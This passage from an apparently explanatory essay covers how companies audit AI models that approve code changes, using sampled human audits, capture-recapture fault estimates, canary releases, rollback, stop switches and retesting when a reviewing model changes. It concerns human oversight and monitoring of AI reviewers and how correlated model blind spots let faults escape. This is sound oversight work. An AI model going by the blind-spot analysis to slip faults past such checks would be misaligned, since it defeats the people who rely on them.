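A model can extend the audit if people check its work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google's engineers verify a varied sample of incident records, then use it to calibrate labels that programs produce in bulk. A model could similarly examine all 10,000 passed changes and flag 200. If auditors checked 100 of the flagged changes and found 30 bad, they could estimate that about 60 of the 200 were bad. They would also have to check some unflagged changes. Even if they checked 300 of those and found none bad, there could still be 98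 bad changes among the 9,800 the model didn't flag.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two reviewers who examine the same changes separately can provide a rough estimate of the total number of faults. If one finds *n₁* real faults, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* faults appear on both lists, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Ana finds 20 faults and Ben finds 30, including 10 of Ana's. Ben found half of Ana's faults, so he presumably found half of all faults, which puts the total at 60. This assumes Ben is no more likely to find a fault Ana found than one she missed.

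Song's cross-model experiment can test the formula, because the number of planted errors is known. Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists:

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

The two models together found 85 of the 150 planted errors. The formula implies that about 17 remained undetected, but the actual number was 65. GPT-5.4 found 62.5% of the errors that Claude had found but only 43% of all the errors. When models tend to miss the same errors, the formula therefore underestimates how many remain.

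Two reviews by the same model give an even lower estimate. Two of Claude's reviews together found 64 errors. If one of them was the review that found 56, the other found either 37 or 29, and the formula estimates a total of 71 or 77 errors, respectively.

The estimate is best treated as a minimum when the reviewers are similar, but it can be too high when they specialise. For example, a security scanner and a pricing expert might each find 20 faults and share only one, which gives an estimate of 400. A second shared fault would cut it to 200, so the estimate is very unstable when the overlap is small. Only confirmed faults should be counted, because a false alarm on one list also inflates the estimate.

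### Following changes after the merge

Some faults become known only when they cause trouble in production. For each merged change, the company should record any revert, urgent repair, incident or customer refund that engineers trace to it. If the gate stopped 30 faults that would have caused an incident and missed 10 others, its recall appears to be 75%. The true figure will be lower if more missed faults have yet to appear.

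Tracing a failure to its cause can be slow when many changes go out together. Meta engineers Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano describe this problem in Meta Tech Podcast's *Configurations* (2026). Meta tests some configuration changes, which alter the settings of running services, in batches of a hundred or more. Finding the faulty one by repeatedly splitting the batch used to take at least 8 to 10 hours. An AI system now picks the five changes most likely to be at fault, and engineers test those before resorting to the full search.

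Comparisons between groups of merged changes need care. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites figures from Intercom, a software company that lets AI approve some changes. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not who approved it, and people may have kept the harder tasks. Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that a person had approved every change that caused a past outage, but that would be true of any company where people approved everything until recently.

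Faults take time to appear, so the company also needs to compare changes that have been in production for the same length of time. For example, it can compare each month's changes after 30 and 90 days.

Ordinary monitoring won't reveal every fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system that groups complaints from support requests, forums and social media to find failures that other monitoring missed. A similar system could detect the double charges, which never raised the error rate. It probably wouldn't detect the faulty permission check, because suspended members who can still read documents have little reason to complain.

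### Releasing a change in stages

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that code takes 12 minutes on average to go from merge to production. At that speed, a fault can reach customers long before an auditor reads the change. A canary release limits the harm and provides evidence about the new code.

In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, so only 1% of all requests fail. That small overall rise could be mistaken for ordinary errors, so engineers have to measure the old and new versions separately. They should also measure both over the same period. A version released on Monday might look worse than its predecessor only because customers use the service differently on weekdays and weekends.

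The comparison fails if the new version damages something both versions use, such as a database. Both may then get worse together, and the new version will look no worse than the old. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed standards.

Releasing in stages matters for Meta's configuration changes because a change can reach every server within about five seconds. On the faster of two routes, Meta tries a change on test servers for 10 to 15 minutes, then in one region for about 10 minutes, and then releases it everywhere. Aghav describes a fault that would have taken down most of Meta's advertising services, but engineers noticed it in a small production environment that served less than 1% of traffic. In another case, an Instagram change that caused visible errors reached four regions before engineers stopped it.

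Health checks can also raise false alarms, and engineers may learn to ignore them. Romano recalls a change that crashed servers in testing. Its author tried again, apparently assuming the failure was noise. Meta now combines the results of repeated attempts, and in that case the author received an automatic message to stop. The company also runs A/A tests, which compare two identical groups, to find checks that fail for no reason. Romano says measuring precision and recall on labelled data helped Meta cut the noise almost tenfold.

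#### A trial that is too small

The fault that Aghav describes was large enough to show up in a small trial, but a rare fault may not show up. Suppose the payment service handles a million payments a day, and the faulty retry rule charges the customer twice in one of every 100,000 payments. A one-day trial on 1% of traffic would cover 10,000 payments and produce an average of 0.1 double charges, so there is a 90% chance that it would produce none. After a full release, about ten customers a day would pay twice.

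The trial would have to cover about 300,000 payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one double charge. That would take 30 days at 1% of traffic or six days at 5%. Engineers would still notice the double charge only if they were counting charges per order.

A company can run more code under realistic conditions by copying live traffic to the new version and discarding its responses. Copied payment requests could still charge real cards unless engineers connect the new version to a fake processor, such as the one from the lost-response test.

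#### Rollback and late faults

Automatic rollback returns traffic to the old version when a chosen measure crosses a limit. For the retry rule, one order with two charges could trigger a rollback, because that should never happen. Error rates need a limit relative to the old version, since some errors are normal.

A rollback leaves the fault in the main branch, so the next release will bring it back unless somebody also reverts the change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when changes arrive quickly, an older version may also lack security fixes merged since. They recommend switches that turn off individual pieces of code. They also suggest letting AI write a fix quickly, but that fix needs checking too.

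Some faults appear only after a trial has ended. Google notes that performance faults usually need heavy traffic, so a trial run when traffic is low may miss them. At Meta, some services read certain settings only when they start, so a bad setting can go unnoticed until the next restart, and Meta forces some of these services to restart during the trial. A fault in a monthly billing job could stay hidden for weeks, so engineers should keep the off switch at least until the job has run.

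Staged release therefore supplements the gate rather than replacing it. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the navigation app's incidents. The other three-quarters would still have to be prevented in other ways.

### Verifiers that check verifiers

Whatever checks a merge gate also needs checking. An auditor can check the model reviewer, and planted faults can test the auditor, but somebody must still judge whether those faults are realistic. Adding another model at the top doesn't solve this, because it may miss the same problems as the models below it.

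A company can stop adding layers of verification once some of its evidence comes from something other than a verifier's opinion. For example, a test that shows one order being charged twice gives the same result whoever runs it. Google applies this idea to its incident-response agents. A model grades an agent's reasoning, but fixed rules score the agent's proposed repair and accept only an exact match with the verified answer, including the right program and version.

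Observed outcomes are useful for a similar reason. If a customer was charged twice, the payment code is faulty even if five models approved it. Random human audits can catch faults that no test anticipated and that haven't yet caused visible harm. Even if the auditors consistently catch only half of the bad changes, the number they find will tend to double when the true number doubles.

This limits the regress but doesn't eliminate it, because a fault can still go undetected if no test covers it, no auditor recognises it and nobody notices its effects. That is a real danger for permissions, so the company could ask outside security specialists to try to read documents they shouldn't see.

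A named person should be able to act on the results by suspending automatic merging immediately, without asking the teams whose changes are waiting. Engineers at Google have a "Red Button" that can pause everything the company's production agents are doing. Adams and colleagues describe controls at Meta that pause automatic merging for a particular use after a safety incident. People will probably use a narrow control like this more readily, because it doesn't stop everyone else's work.

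The person in charge needs the audit results and the counts of escaped faults as well as the switch. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, a reviewer who can't see the evidence or stop the action only makes the decision look legitimate. The company should also test the switch from time to time and make sure people can review the changes that queue up when it is used.

### When to test the gate again

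Measurements of a gate apply only to the version that the company tested. Stark describes a rule at Ona, a software company that lets an AI agent approve low-risk changes. A named executive must approve any change to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the agent's review prompt, and a new model counts as a material change. Approval should depend on new test results, and the right test depends on what has changed:

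| What has changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The generator | Audit a new sample of its changes, because old incidents came from older authors and tools |
| The model reviewer | Run the old and new reviewers on the same incidents, planted faults and harmless changes |
| The review prompt | Repeat the same comparison, with some cases that the prompt's author hasn't seen |
| The threshold | Audit the changes that pass only because of the new threshold |
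| The number of escaped faults has risen | Replay the new faults and audit similar changes that passed |

When a company replaces the model that reviews its code, it should compare which faults the two models catch as well as how many. If the old model caught 60 of 100 known faults and the new one catches 65, the new one may still miss 10 that the old one caught. If those 10 are all permission faults, the company should keep the old model for reviewing permissions or add another check.

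A rise in escaped faults is an unreliable warning because the numbers are small. A company that averages four a month will find eight or more in about one month out of 20 by chance alone. If it investigates only when it finds at least nine, it will have few false alarms, but if the true rate doubles to eight a month, it will still find fewer than nine in about 59% of months. One serious escaped fault should therefore be enough to prompt a replay, whatever the monthly total.

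The company should also run a fixed set of tests on a schedule, since a supplier may update a model without notice. If the results worsen, a person should review changes on the affected route until the company finds the cause. A new version of the gate can then run in shadow on the same changes, and the named person can restore automatic merging once its results are good enough.
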